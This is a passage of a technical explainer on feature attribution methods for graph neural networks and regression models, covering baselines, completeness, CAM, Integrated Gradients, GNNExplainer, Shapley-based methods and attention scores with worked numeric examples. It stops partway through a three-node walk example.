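# Feature attribution for graph neural networks and for regression and other non-classification outputs

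## Attribution on images, graph neural networks, and outputs that are not classes

Feature attribution techniques explain a single prediction of a trained machine learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Researchers developed most of the standard techniques on neural networks that classify photographs. They have since extended them to graph neural networks, whose input is a set of objects and the connections between them (such as a molecule or a social network), and to models that predict a quantity such as a price or an energy. Both extensions undermine assumptions that went unstated because photographs and class labels satisfy them.

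An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns one score per class, such as "dog" or "cat". An attribution method divides one of these scores among the pixels. If it divides the "dog" score, pixels with positive attributions raised that score and pixels with negative attributions lowered it.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution relative to a baseline, a second input that stands for "feature absent". For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, an attribution is a list of numbers $R_1, \dots, R_n$, where $R_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction relative to $x'$. The paper justifies the baseline by noting that people who hold a cause responsible for an outcome compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition, it proposes a black image as the baseline,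 and it advises developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero.

With a baseline in place, one can require that the books balance:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is completeness, which other papers call conservation, efficiency or summation-to-delta. Sundararajan and colleagues think it matters most when people use the output as a number and not only to pick the top label, such as in a model that estimates insurance premiums.

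### The standard methods

The cheapest method is Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input multiplies the output's sensitivity to a feature by the feature's value. Its weakness is that it uses the slope at only one point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the method gives $x$ no credit for the output, even though $x$ alone produced it.

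Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the integral of the slopes along a line is the difference between the function's values at its ends. In practice, the method needs between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network.

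The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the joint winnings of a group of players. Let $x_S$ be the input in which only the features in the set $S$ keep their values and all others sit at the baseline. With $N$ features,

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!} \, \big[ f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S) \big]$$

The formula gives the average change in the output when feature $i$ is switched on, taken over all orders in which the features can be switched on one at a time. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) places six earlier attribution methods in a single additive class and uses game theory to derive a unique solution for that class. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, since the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*,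 Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) put the limit at 15 to 20 features for most problems. With more features, people estimate the values by sampling.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, works backwards through the network. It starts with the output value and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each of them supplied, and repeats this until it reaches the input:

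$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}} \, R_k, \qquad z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is its weight into neuron $k$. The scores have the same total at every layer, so completeness follows, with the zero input as an unstated baseline. Bach and colleagues also show that completeness alone constrains the scores very little. They construct a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Its scores sum to the output, but every pixel's score has the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against the prediction.

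LRP is closely related to gradient methods. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that its basic version (the ε-rule, which adds a tiny constant to the denominator) gives the same scores as Gradient × Input on any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. If the network also has no biases (additive constants), both methods are complete. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists Gradient × Input as complete only for linear models, which is too strict. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, which is enough for the scores to sum to the output.

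The last two methods stop short of the pixels. Class activation mapping (CAM), from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applies to image networks of one particular shape: the last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, the network averages each map over the image, and a single linear layer with weights $w_k^c$ turns the averages into the score for class $c$. The explanation at position $p$ is

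$$M^c_p = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_p$$

which is the share of the class score that arises at that position. Summed over positions, the map returns the class score up to a constant factor, provided the output layer has no bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it hardly affects classification, and they add that the technique also works for regression. There the bias deserves more care: a network that predicts ages around 40 may hold much of that 40 in its bias, outside the map.

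Grad-CAM removes the restriction on the network's shape. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the weights with averaged gradients of the output $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L^c_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_p \Big)$$

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how strongly the output responds to it on average. On a CAM-shaped network, these weights match CAM's up to a constant. The outer ReLU removes negative values because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that support the class. That is reasonable for a class such as "dog", but for a predicted house price it discards everything that lowered the price, so the attributions no longer satisfy completeness.

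These differences vanish on a linear model. Ancona and colleagues take a formula that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The prediction is 115,000. Against a zero baseline, Gradient × Input attributes 105,000 to the first investment and 10,000 to the second. Integrated Gradients gives the same result because the slope is constant. The Shapley value does too, because the first investment adds 105,000 whether or not the second is present. LRP splits the 115,000 in proportion to the two terms, which gives the same amounts. CAM also multiplies weight by activation, on the network's linear last layer. The slopes alone, 1.05 and 10, would rank the investments the other way round, because they measure the return on an additional dollar rather than each investment's contribution to the 115,000.

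If the baseline is instead 90,000 and 1,000 dollars, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give 10,500 to the first investment and nothing to the second. The model and the prediction are unchanged, and both sets of scores are correct for their own baseline.

Attribution methods can disagree on nonlinear models even when they use the same baseline. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$ with the whole output of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. They consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they compare, scores add up correctly over every subset of features only when the model behaves linearly. A single score per feature cannot separately represent an effect that depends on two features together. Such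 effects are common in graph networks, and some methods for these networks score walks, the node-by-node routes that information takes through the layers, instead of single features.

### What the image classifier supplies for free

Every image that a given classifier accepts has the same number of pixels in the same arrangement. Each pixel's value can vary continuously, so Integrated Gradients can follow a straight line from a black image to the input. Graphs, by contrast, vary in size, their nodes have no natural order, and an edge is either present or absent.

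A black image is a convenient baseline for image models because it has the right input shape, most people would accept it as "nothing", and the models tend to give it a score near zero. However, *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that a black image is usually a statistical outlier for a trained model, so the explanation starts from an implausible input. Dark pixels also get almost no attribution however much they matter, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is close to zero for them. The same paper suggests that there may be no baseline that is both consistent across inputs and close to the data. It is harder still to find an equivalent baseline for molecules, because a graph with no atoms is hardly a molecule.

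A predicted temperature or price has no decision threshold. Bach and colleagues assume a classifier whose output is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent; for probabilities, they subtract 0.5. Zero is then the point of greatest uncertainty, so a score that measures the output's distance from zero measures evidence for or against the class.

### Graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Each node has a list of numbers called its features, and edges may have features too. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses molecular graphs whose node features encode the type of atom and whose edge features encode the type of bond.

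A graph neural network (GNN) gives every node a state, which at the start is its feature vector, and updates all states layer by layer. The update is message passing. For node $v$ with neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$, layer $l$ computes

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = U\Big( h_v^{(l)}, \; \bigoplus_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} M\big(h_v^{(l)}, h_u^{(l)}, e_{uv}\big) \Big)$$

The function $M$ computes a message from a neighbour's state and the edge features $e_{uv}$. The operation $\bigoplus$ combines the messages and does not depend on their order; a sum is one example. The function $U$ merges the result with the node's own state. Because $M$ and $U$ are the same at every node, one trained network can handle graphs of any size. After $L$ layers, a node's state depends on everything up to $L$ steps away.

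Architectures differ mainly in how they weight the neighbours, and three of them recur in work on attribution. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) takes a plain sum and passes it through a small feed-forward network (MLP):

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big( (1+\epsilon)\, h_v^{(l)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(l)} \Big)$$

The number $\epsilon$, fixed or learned, sets how much the node's own state counts. It has nothing to do with the ε in LRP.

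The graph convolutional network (GCN) divides each term by the degrees of the two nodes, where the degree $d$ is the number of neighbours, with the node itself counted as one of them:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big( \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}} \, W h_u^{(l)} \Big)$$

Here $W$ is a learned weight matrix and $\sigma$ a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The graph attention network (GAT) replaces the fixed fraction with a learned coefficient:

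$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big( \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} \alpha_{vu} \, W h_u^{(l)} \Big)$$

The network computes $\alpha_{vu}$ from the states of $v$ and $u$, and a softmax makes the coefficients at each node add up to one.

Suppose a node with state 1 has two neighbours. One has state 2 and no other connections, and the other has state 4 and two further neighbours. Ignoring learned weights and nonlinearities, a GIN with $\epsilon = 0$ yields 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. A GCN, with degrees 3, 2 and 4 (counting self-loops), yields 1/3 + 2/√6 + 4/√12, or about 2.30. A GAT with coefficients 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 yields 2.8. A neighbour's coefficient is always 1 in the GIN, but in the GCN and the GAT the coefficient on one edge depends on which other edges exist. This dependence complicates any test of fidelity, which measures how much removing the supposedly important part of the graph changes the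 output.

Papers use these names more loosely than the formulas suggest. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use "GCN" for a network whose messages depend on node states alone. They compare it with a GAT, an "MPNN" that also learns edge states, and "Graph Nets", which add a state for the whole graph.

The readout turns the final node states into the output, and its form depends on the task. In a node-level task, the readout predicts a property of each node from that node's state, such as the node's role in a pattern of five connected nodes. In an edge-level task, it combines the states of two nodes, for example to predict whether two members of a social network know each other. In a graph-level task, it pools the states of all the nodes, usually with a sum or a mean, and then predicts a property of the whole graph, such as whether a molecule contains a benzene ring or how soluble it is.

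A sum followed by a linear layer with weights $w$ gives

$$\hat{y} = \sum_v w^\top h_v^{(L)} + b$$

This is CAM's structure with nodes in place of image positions, and Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues apply CAM accordingly, giving node $v$ the score $w^\top h_v^{(L)}$. Because $h_v^{(L)}$ already mixes in the states of nodes up to $L$ steps away, a high score on one atom may be due in large part to the atoms around it.

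### Quantities and other outputs

Regression predicts a real-valued quantity instead of a category. Very often the quantity has a unit, unlike a class score, and Letzgus and colleagues want the explanation to be in the same unit. Completeness makes this possible because if the attribution scores add up to a difference in dollars, each score is an amount in dollars, as in the investment example.

The attribution formulas don't have to change for regression. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for networks with outputs between 0 and 1, but their completeness result covers any real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere. The difficulty is in interpreting the scores. Attributions that start from zero explain why the capital is 115,000 dollars rather than zero, but an investor may want to know why it is 115,000 rather than 100,000. Here 100,000 is the reference value,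 the output that someone wants the prediction compared with. A classifier's threshold serves as the reference value by default, but a regression model has no such default. Letzgus and colleagues therefore advise against applying classification methods to regression models without adapting them.

Models also return vectors, such as the forces on the atoms of a molecule, as well as similarities between two inputs and estimates of their own uncertainty. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM works with any differentiable output, including a word in an image caption or the answer to a question about a picture. Each formula needs a single number to start from, so for a vector the user must first choose one component or a function that combines the components into one number.

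## What counts as a feature when the input is a graph

A graph has no single natural unit of attribution like the pixel in a photograph. If a network predicts that a molecule is toxic, the credit could go to an atom, one property of that atom (such as its element), a bond, the message that passes one way along the bond, or a group of atoms as a whole. Whoever explains the prediction must pick a unit and then decide what the graph looks like without it.

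### Units, and how scores move between them

The best unit to score depends on the question. Xie and Lu (2019), in *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method*, explain predictions on citation networks, where each node's feature vector is long and mostly zero. They consider a single feature too small a unit for such data and score whole nodes. Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, study which climate and land-use conditions change how densely networks of plants and pollinating insects are connected. These conditions are node features, so the researchers score each feature and combine its scores over all nodes.

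Adding up the scores of a node's features gives a score for the node, and these node scores still satisfy completeness. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 graph networks with hand-set weights, adds up absolute values instead. An atom whose element contributes +0.3 and whose hydrogen count contributes −0.3 then scores 0.6 rather than 0. This may be good enough for ranking atoms, but it loses the signs of the contributions and their total.

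Edge scores usually have to move too, since the known correct attributions in many benchmarks mark nodes. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, give half of each edge's score to each endpoint:

$$\tilde a_i = a_i + \sum_{j} \frac{e_{ij}}{2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of atom $i$ and $e_{ij}$ the score of the pair $(i, j)$. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues do the same. Matuszek and colleagues give the full edge score to both endpoints, which counts every edge twice. When all the scores come from edges, this doubles the atom scores but doesn't change their ranking.

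Both rules favour nodes with many edges. Suppose an edge between two people in a social network scores 0.6, and a third person has ten edges that score 0.1 each. When each edge's score is split equally between its ends, the first two people get 0.3 each and the third gets 0.5, even though the first edge scored six times as high as any of the ten.

An undirected edge carries two messages per layer, one in each direction, with different contents and, in a GAT, different attention coefficients. Adding the scores for the two directions gives a score for the edge, but the two scores can't be recovered from their sum. Finer-grained methods score an edge separately in every layer, or score whole walks, as GNN-LRP does.

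Groups of nodes are harder to score than single nodes. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, argue that node and edge scores do not convert into scores for subgraphs. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of three nodes are present, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each node has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the values of two nodes add up to 2/3. If those two nodes are instead treated as a single player, their presence raises the output from 0 to 1 whether or not the third node is there, so their Shapley value is 1.

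### CAM and Grad-CAM on node states

Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, build a network with the architecture that CAM requires. Three graph convolution layers update the node states, the readout averages the final states over all $N$ nodes, and one softmax layer classifies the average. They compute CAM's node scores as described earlier and apply a ReLU to them. Before the ReLU, the scores add up to $N y^c$, where $y^c$ is the score for class $c$ before the softmax. The factor $N$ is constant in an image network with a fixed number of positions, but it varies between graphs with different numbers of nodes. If a molecule of 10 atoms and one of 40 atoms both have a class score of 2, the CAM scores add up to 20 in the first and 80 in the second. The scores therefore have to be divided by $N$ before atoms are compared across molecules,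 unless the readout is a sum, which removes the factor.

Grad-CAM extends to graphs in the same way, averaging gradients over nodes instead of image positions. In this network, it differs from CAM only at earlier layers, where the gradient varies between nodes because they have different positions in the graph.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues multiply each node's state by that node's own gradient instead of by the average over nodes. If the output rises with a feature at one atom and falls equally fast with the same feature at another, the averaged weight is zero and both atoms score zero. With separate gradients, one atom gets a positive score and the other a negative one. This version also keeps negative scores, which the ReLU in Pope and colleagues' version removes. Two papers that report "Grad-CAM" on a graph may therefore have computed different scores.

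### Integrated Gradients and the null graph

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline graph. In Sundararajan and colleagues' chemistry example, the baseline keeps the molecule's atoms and pairs of atoms but sets all their features to zero. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use a "null graph", which has the same nodes and edges as the input, but every node and edge has the type "unspecified", an extra category alongside types such as carbon, nitrogen and double bond.

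A network that was never trained on a null graph may give it an arbitrary output. By completeness, the scores add up to the prediction minus that output, so the explanation depends on an arbitrary number. If the network predicts 0.97 for a molecule and 0.9 for its null graph, the scores add up to only 0.07.

McCloskey and colleagues found that they had to train the network on the baseline. Each of their batches of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 baseline molecules with the label 1 and 33 with the label 0. For an input that has each label half of the time, the average cross-entropy loss is $-\tfrac12 \log p - \tfrac12 \log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.5$, and the trained network predicted 0.5 for the baseline. The scores of the molecule predicted at 0.97 then add up to $0.97 - 0.5 = 0.47$. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use fewer baseline examples. They add null graphs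 for 20% of the positive examples and label each one positive or negative with equal probability.

The recipe doesn't help someone who wants to explain a finished model without retraining it. It also affects what the scores mean, because the null graph keeps the molecule's shape. For example, without the extra training, a network that counts atoms and ignores their types gives a molecule and its null graph the same output, so every score is zero. With the training, the network has to predict 0.5 for every null graph, large or small, so the effect of size ends up spread over the atom types.

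The straight line from the null graph to the input also runs through graphs that cannot exist, in which every atom is, say, 40% carbon and 60% unspecified. Matuszek and colleagues traced an error to this. One of their hand-built networks contains a unit that detects a nitrogen with four carbon neighbours. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, each carbon sends a message of size $\alpha^3$, because the message is a product of the sender's, the receiver's and the bond's features, and all three have the value $\alpha$. The unit computes

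$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

which is zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. From there on, every carbon attached to the nitrogen has a positive gradient, including one that isn't part of the motif the network detects. In one molecule this carbon received a higher score than two atoms of the motif. The network finds the motif whether the carbon is there or not. It fails only when the carbon is partly there, and then its output falls to 0. For this motif, Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms imperfectly in roughly 15% of cases.

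### Gates on edges: GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

Types can in principle vary continuously, whereas an edge either exists or does not. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) object to gradient methods for this reason in *GNNExplainer*, writing that with discrete inputs such as the list of edges, gradients can be very large but only on very small intervals.

A common remedy is to multiply the message on each edge by a gate, a number $z_{uv}$ between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the message unchanged, and a gate of 0 blocks it. Integrated Gradients can then go from a baseline with every gate at 0 to the original graph, where every gate is 1. With gates, the GIN sum 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 from the previous section becomes $1 + 2z_1 + 4z_2$. The two edges get scores of 2 and 4, and the remaining 1 is the output with no edges. In a GCN, you also have to decide whether closing a gate lowers the node's degree,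 and the results of deletion tests depend on that choice.

GNNExplainer searches for the best gates instead of integrating over them. Ying and colleagues start from the idea that a good explanation is a small subgraph $G_S$ that carries as much information as possible about the prediction $Y$. In terms of mutual information, they maximise

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is a constant. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, the model's uncertainty when it sees only the subgraph.

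A graph has exponentially many subgraphs, so GNNExplainer doesn't test them one by one. It treats the subgraph as random, with each edge present independently with its own probability. It then evaluates the model once, on the average graph, instead of averaging over many random ones. This shortcut would be valid under a convexity assumption, which the paper acknowledges neural networks do not satisfy. The paper justifies the shortcut by the quality of the results. The average graph is the adjacency matrix $A$ (1 for an edge, 0 for none) with every entry multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. It is written $A \odot \sigma(M)$, where $M$ is the mask to learn and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into that range.

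The last step replaces the entropy with a cross-entropy for one class $y$, normally the one that the model predicted:

$$\min_M \; -\log P\big(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M), X\big)$$

Replacing the entropy with the cross-entropy for class $y$ changes what is being explained as well as the amount of computation. The entropy is low whenever the model is certain of any class, but the cross-entropy is low only when the model favours $y$. Gradient descent adjusts the mask $M$, with one penalty on its size and another that pushes its entries towards 0 or 1. The user then keeps the edges with high weights as the explanation subgraph.

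The objective rewards masks that raise the probability of $y$, even above its original value. If the model gives $y$ a probability of 0.90 on the full graph, a mask that raises it to 0.99 has a lower loss (0.010 against 0.105). Edges that lower the probability of $y$ therefore lose their weight, as do edges that have no effect, so a weight near zero does not distinguish the two. The cross-entropy has no direct equivalent for real-valued outputs, which matters a good deal in regression experiments.

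The method also learns a single feature mask that all nodes in the subgraph share. Setting masked features to zero would hide the importance of features that matter because their values are near zero, so Ying and colleagues replace masked features with values sampled from the data.

A mask with partly open gates distorts the graph and can add meaning that was not in it, a problem that Duval and Malliaros (2021) describe in *GraphSVX* as introduced evidence. PGExplainer, from Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, reduces this problem by sampling gates that are close to 0 or 1 in a way that still allows gradients to pass. It differs from GNNExplainer mainly in that it trains one small neural network on many predictions instead of optimising a new mask for each one. That network then produces edge weights for graphs it has not seen before.

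The small network scores an edge from the final states of its two endpoints, so it can use only the information those states still contain. In the networks of Matuszek and colleagues, many nodes end with a state of zero, including motif nodes that passed on their information in earlier layers. PGExplainer can't distinguish motif edges from other edges when both endpoints have a state of zero. The researchers suspect that trained networks have a similar problem when repeated averaging makes the node states nearly alike, but they have not tested this.

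### Shapley values for nodes and for subgraphs

Shapley values suit graphs better in one respect than methods that need values between a feature's presence and absence, because they only compare the two. GraphSVX, from Duval and Malliaros, explains a prediction for a node $v$. The players are the other nodes and the features of $v$. The features of the other nodes are not players, since a node's presence already covers them. An absent feature takes its average value in the dataset, and an absent node loses all its edges.

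If edges are cut and a node three steps from $v$ is the only one present, nothing connects it to $v$, so its effect seems to be zero. GraphSVX therefore restores a shortest path between the two and gives the nodes between them average features.

With $F$ features and $N$ nodes in the graph, there are $2^{F+N-1}$ combinations to try. GraphSVX drops nodes more than $k$ steps away, which cannot affect the prediction of a $k$-layer network, and features whose value is close to the average. It then varies the nodes with all features present, and separately varies the features with no neighbours present. For 10 features and 10 nodes besides the one being explained, this reduces about a million combinations to 2,048. GraphSVX samples from these and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients are the scores.

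When we treat nodes and features separately, the feature scores add up to the prediction for $v$ without any neighbours, minus the average prediction, and the node scores add up to the change that the neighbours bring. If the average prediction is 0.25, the prediction for $v$ alone is 0.60 and the full prediction is 0.90, then the feature scores add up to 0.35 and the node scores to 0.30. The proof that these scores are Shapley values requires a linear model and independent features, so for a real network they are approximations.

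Yuan and colleagues' SubgraphX scores a connected subgraph by treating it as one player and each remaining node as a separate player. There are again too many candidate subgraphs to try them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. The search starts with the whole graph and removes nodes step by step until the subgraph is small enough. It gives priority to removals that led to high Shapley values in earlier rounds, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. After a set number of rounds, it returns the best small subgraph it found.

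To save time, SubgraphX estimates each Shapley value by sampling and considers only nodes within $L$ steps of the subgraph, where $L$ is the number of message-passing layers. Nodes farther away exchange no messages with the subgraph, but they can still interact with it in the readout if nonlinear layers follow the pooling. Leaving out the distant nodes misses these interactions.

### Attention weights

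A GAT computes attention coefficients for each edge, and several papers use them as attributions without running a separate attribution method. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues average an edge's coefficients over layers and attention heads, then assign half of the result to each endpoint. Ying and colleagues use the layer average as a baseline, but point out that the coefficients are the same for every prediction, although an edge may matter for one node's label and not for another's.

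*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) corrects this with the computation tree of the node whose prediction is being explained. That node is the root, and each node's children are its neighbours and itself, since attention layers include a self-loop. The tree has one level per layer, and information flows from the leaves to the root. The same edge can appear in several places, and in each place the attention coefficients between it and the root reduce its contribution.

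Their method, GATT, finds every place where the edge appears, multiplies its coefficient there by all the coefficients between that place and the root, and adds up the results. In their example, a two-layer GAT makes a prediction for node 27, and the edge from node 40 to node 27 appears twice. In the second layer it has a coefficient of 0.25 and leads straight to the root. In the first layer it has 0.9, but node 27's self-loop in the second layer then passes on only 0.25 of the result. The score is

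$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$$

A plain average over the two layers gives 0.575, which would be right only if the 0.9 had reached the prediction in full. GATT also scores the two directions of an edge separately, because the message from 27 to 40 is in a different part of the tree. GATT needs no training, and Shin and colleagues found it up to 58 times as fast as PGExplainer when scoring edges for 10,000 nodes.

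Neither version accounts for what the message contains. A coefficient of 0.9 on a state that has no effect on the output still counts as 0.9, and a message that lowers the output counts the same as one that raises it.

### Signed shares, rankings and subgraphs

| Method | What it scores | What "absent" means | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, Grad-CAM | nodes | zero node state | signed scores, or positive ones only if a ReLU follows |
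| Integrated Gradients with a null graph | node and edge features | unspecified type, same shape | signed shares of the output minus the null graph's output |
| GraphSVX | nodes, and features of the target node | node without edges, average feature value | signed shares of the output minus the average output |
| Attention, GATT | edges (GATT: by direction) | no baseline | scores of zero or more |
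| GNNExplainer | edges and feature dimensions | closed gate, sampled feature value | weights from 0 to 1, cut off to give a subgraph |
| PGExplainer | edges | closed gate | weights from 0 to 1 |
| SubgraphX | connected subgraphs | subgraph left out of the coalition | one subgraph |

Signed shares contain the most information. One can rank them by size and cut off the ranking to get a subgraph, but one cannot recover the ranking from the subgraph or the signed shares from the ranking. Anakok and colleagues chose signed shares because their output was a continuous measure of connectivity, and they needed to know whether a condition raised or lowered it. They set aside most mask-based methods, which suit classification and explain with nodes or subgraphs. They also set aside a method based on the squared gradient, which can tell important features from unimportant ones but cannot show whether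 a feature raises or lowers the output.

Someone also has to choose the size of the subgraph. Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the correct answer on their synthetic datasets and to 10 on real ones, where no correct answer was available. Some methods, such as SubgraphX, always return a subgraph, even when there is nothing to find, so Matuszek and colleagues left SubgraphX out of their test on molecules without the motif.

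### Blank nodes, missing nodes and missing edges

Blanking a node erases its content but keeps the node and its edges, while deleting a node also removes its edges, and deleting an edge leaves both of its nodes in place. Only blanking is possible on a pixel grid, because deleting a pixel would leave something that is no longer an image.

The GCN example in the previous section, where a node's new state was about 2.30, shows the difference. If the neighbour with state 4 is blank, with state 0, its term disappears but it still counts towards the degrees, and the output is 1/3 + 2/√6, or about 1.15. If the neighbour is missing, the degrees fall too, and the output is 1/2 + 2/2 = 1.5. The neighbour therefore contributes about 1.15 by the first comparison and 0.80 by the second. In a GIN both comparisons give 4, because a GIN uses a plain sum, which does not depend on the degrees.

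Removing only the edge would give this node the same 1.5. For a prediction about the whole graph, removing the edge and removing the neighbour can give different results, because without the edge the neighbour is still connected to its own two neighbours and still part of the readout. In GraphSVX, Duval and Malliaros cut a node's edges to remove its influence completely. This works when the prediction concerns another node, but they also do it for whole graphs, where a node without edges still contributes its own state to the pooled result.

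A network can be designed so that blanking a node has the same effect as removing it. In the networks of Matuszek and colleagues, a message is a product that includes the features of both the sender and the receiver, so a node with zero features neither sends nor receives anything. They also require that no bias be positive, because with a positive bias, a node that starts at zero can have a nonzero state after one layer and send messages from then on. Ordinary networks usually don't restrict their biases this way. Using average features for a blank node is no safer than using zeros, because the average of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen doesn't match any real atom.

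Sarpong and Commey list "What does feature absence mean?" and "Compared to what?" as separate choices behind every attribution, and the two are distinct on a graph. Blanking the nodes is suited to measuring what the atom types add to a given skeleton. Measuring what an atom's presence adds calls for removing the node, but McCloskey and colleagues warn that this can break the rules of valency, so the model may react to an impossible molecule rather than to the atom's loss.

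### Interchangeable nodes

Two nodes are interchangeable if swapping them, along with others if necessary, leaves the graph unchanged. In a phenyl group, a ring of six carbons with one bond to the rest of the molecule, the two carbons next to the attachment point are interchangeable, and so are the two after them. Message passing applies the same functions at every node and ignores the order of neighbours, so interchangeable nodes have identical states in every layer. An output for the whole graph depends on both nodes in the same way, so nothing in the model justifies giving them different scores. The same holds for an output at one node if the swap leaves that node in place.

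McCloskey and colleagues report scores for a molecule whose label depends on a phenyl group. One pair of matching carbons scores 0.29 and 0.29, the other pair scores 0.09 and 0.09, and the two carbons without a partner score 0.28 and 0.07. Integrated Gradients gives matching nodes equal scores whenever the baseline treats them alike. One of the axioms that define Shapley values requires that players who make the same difference to every coalition receive the same share.

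Other methods can break the symmetry. GNNExplainer starts from random values and its objective penalizes every edge it keeps, so if either of two identical groups is enough for the prediction, it may keep one and drop the other. In the model that needs two of three nodes, all three pairs have a Shapley value of 1, and SubgraphX has to return one of them. The model can also cause the problem. When Matuszek and colleagues tested a readout that takes the maximum over all nodes, gradient methods credited only one copy of a motif in molecules that contained several.

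Comparing the scores of interchangeable nodes is therefore an easy test that doesn't require knowing the correct attribution. If two of them have different scores, the difference comes from random starting values, sampling or the way the method breaks ties. Conversely, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms, which suggests that the network was making little use of the bonds.

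## Effects that belong to several edges at once

In a graph neural network, a message can cross one edge in the first layer and another in the second. It reaches the output only if both edges exist, so part of the output depends on the two edges jointly and cannot be attributed to either one alone. A list of edge scores cannot show this joint part separately. Some methods therefore score combinations of edges, while others divide the joint part among the edges by a fixed rule.

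### A three-node example

An example graph has three nodes in a row, A–B–C, with the features 1, 2 and 3. In each of the network's two layers, every node replaces its state with the sum of its own state (through a self-loop) and its neighbours' states, with no learned weights. The readout adds up the final states.

After the first layer the states are 3, 6 and 5, and after the second they are 9, 14 and 11, so the output is 34. Without the edge A–B, the final states are 1, 10 and 10, and the output falls by 13 to 21. Without B–C, they are 6, 6 and 3, and the output falls by 19 to 15. Without either edge, every node keeps its own feature and the output falls by 28 to 6. The two separate falls add up to 32, which is 4 more than the fall from removing both edges.

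To find the 4, follow each feature to the output. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for the input and one for each layer. In the walk ABC, A's feature moves to B in the first layer and to C in the second. All weights are 1, so each walk adds the feature of its first node to the output. There are 17 walks:

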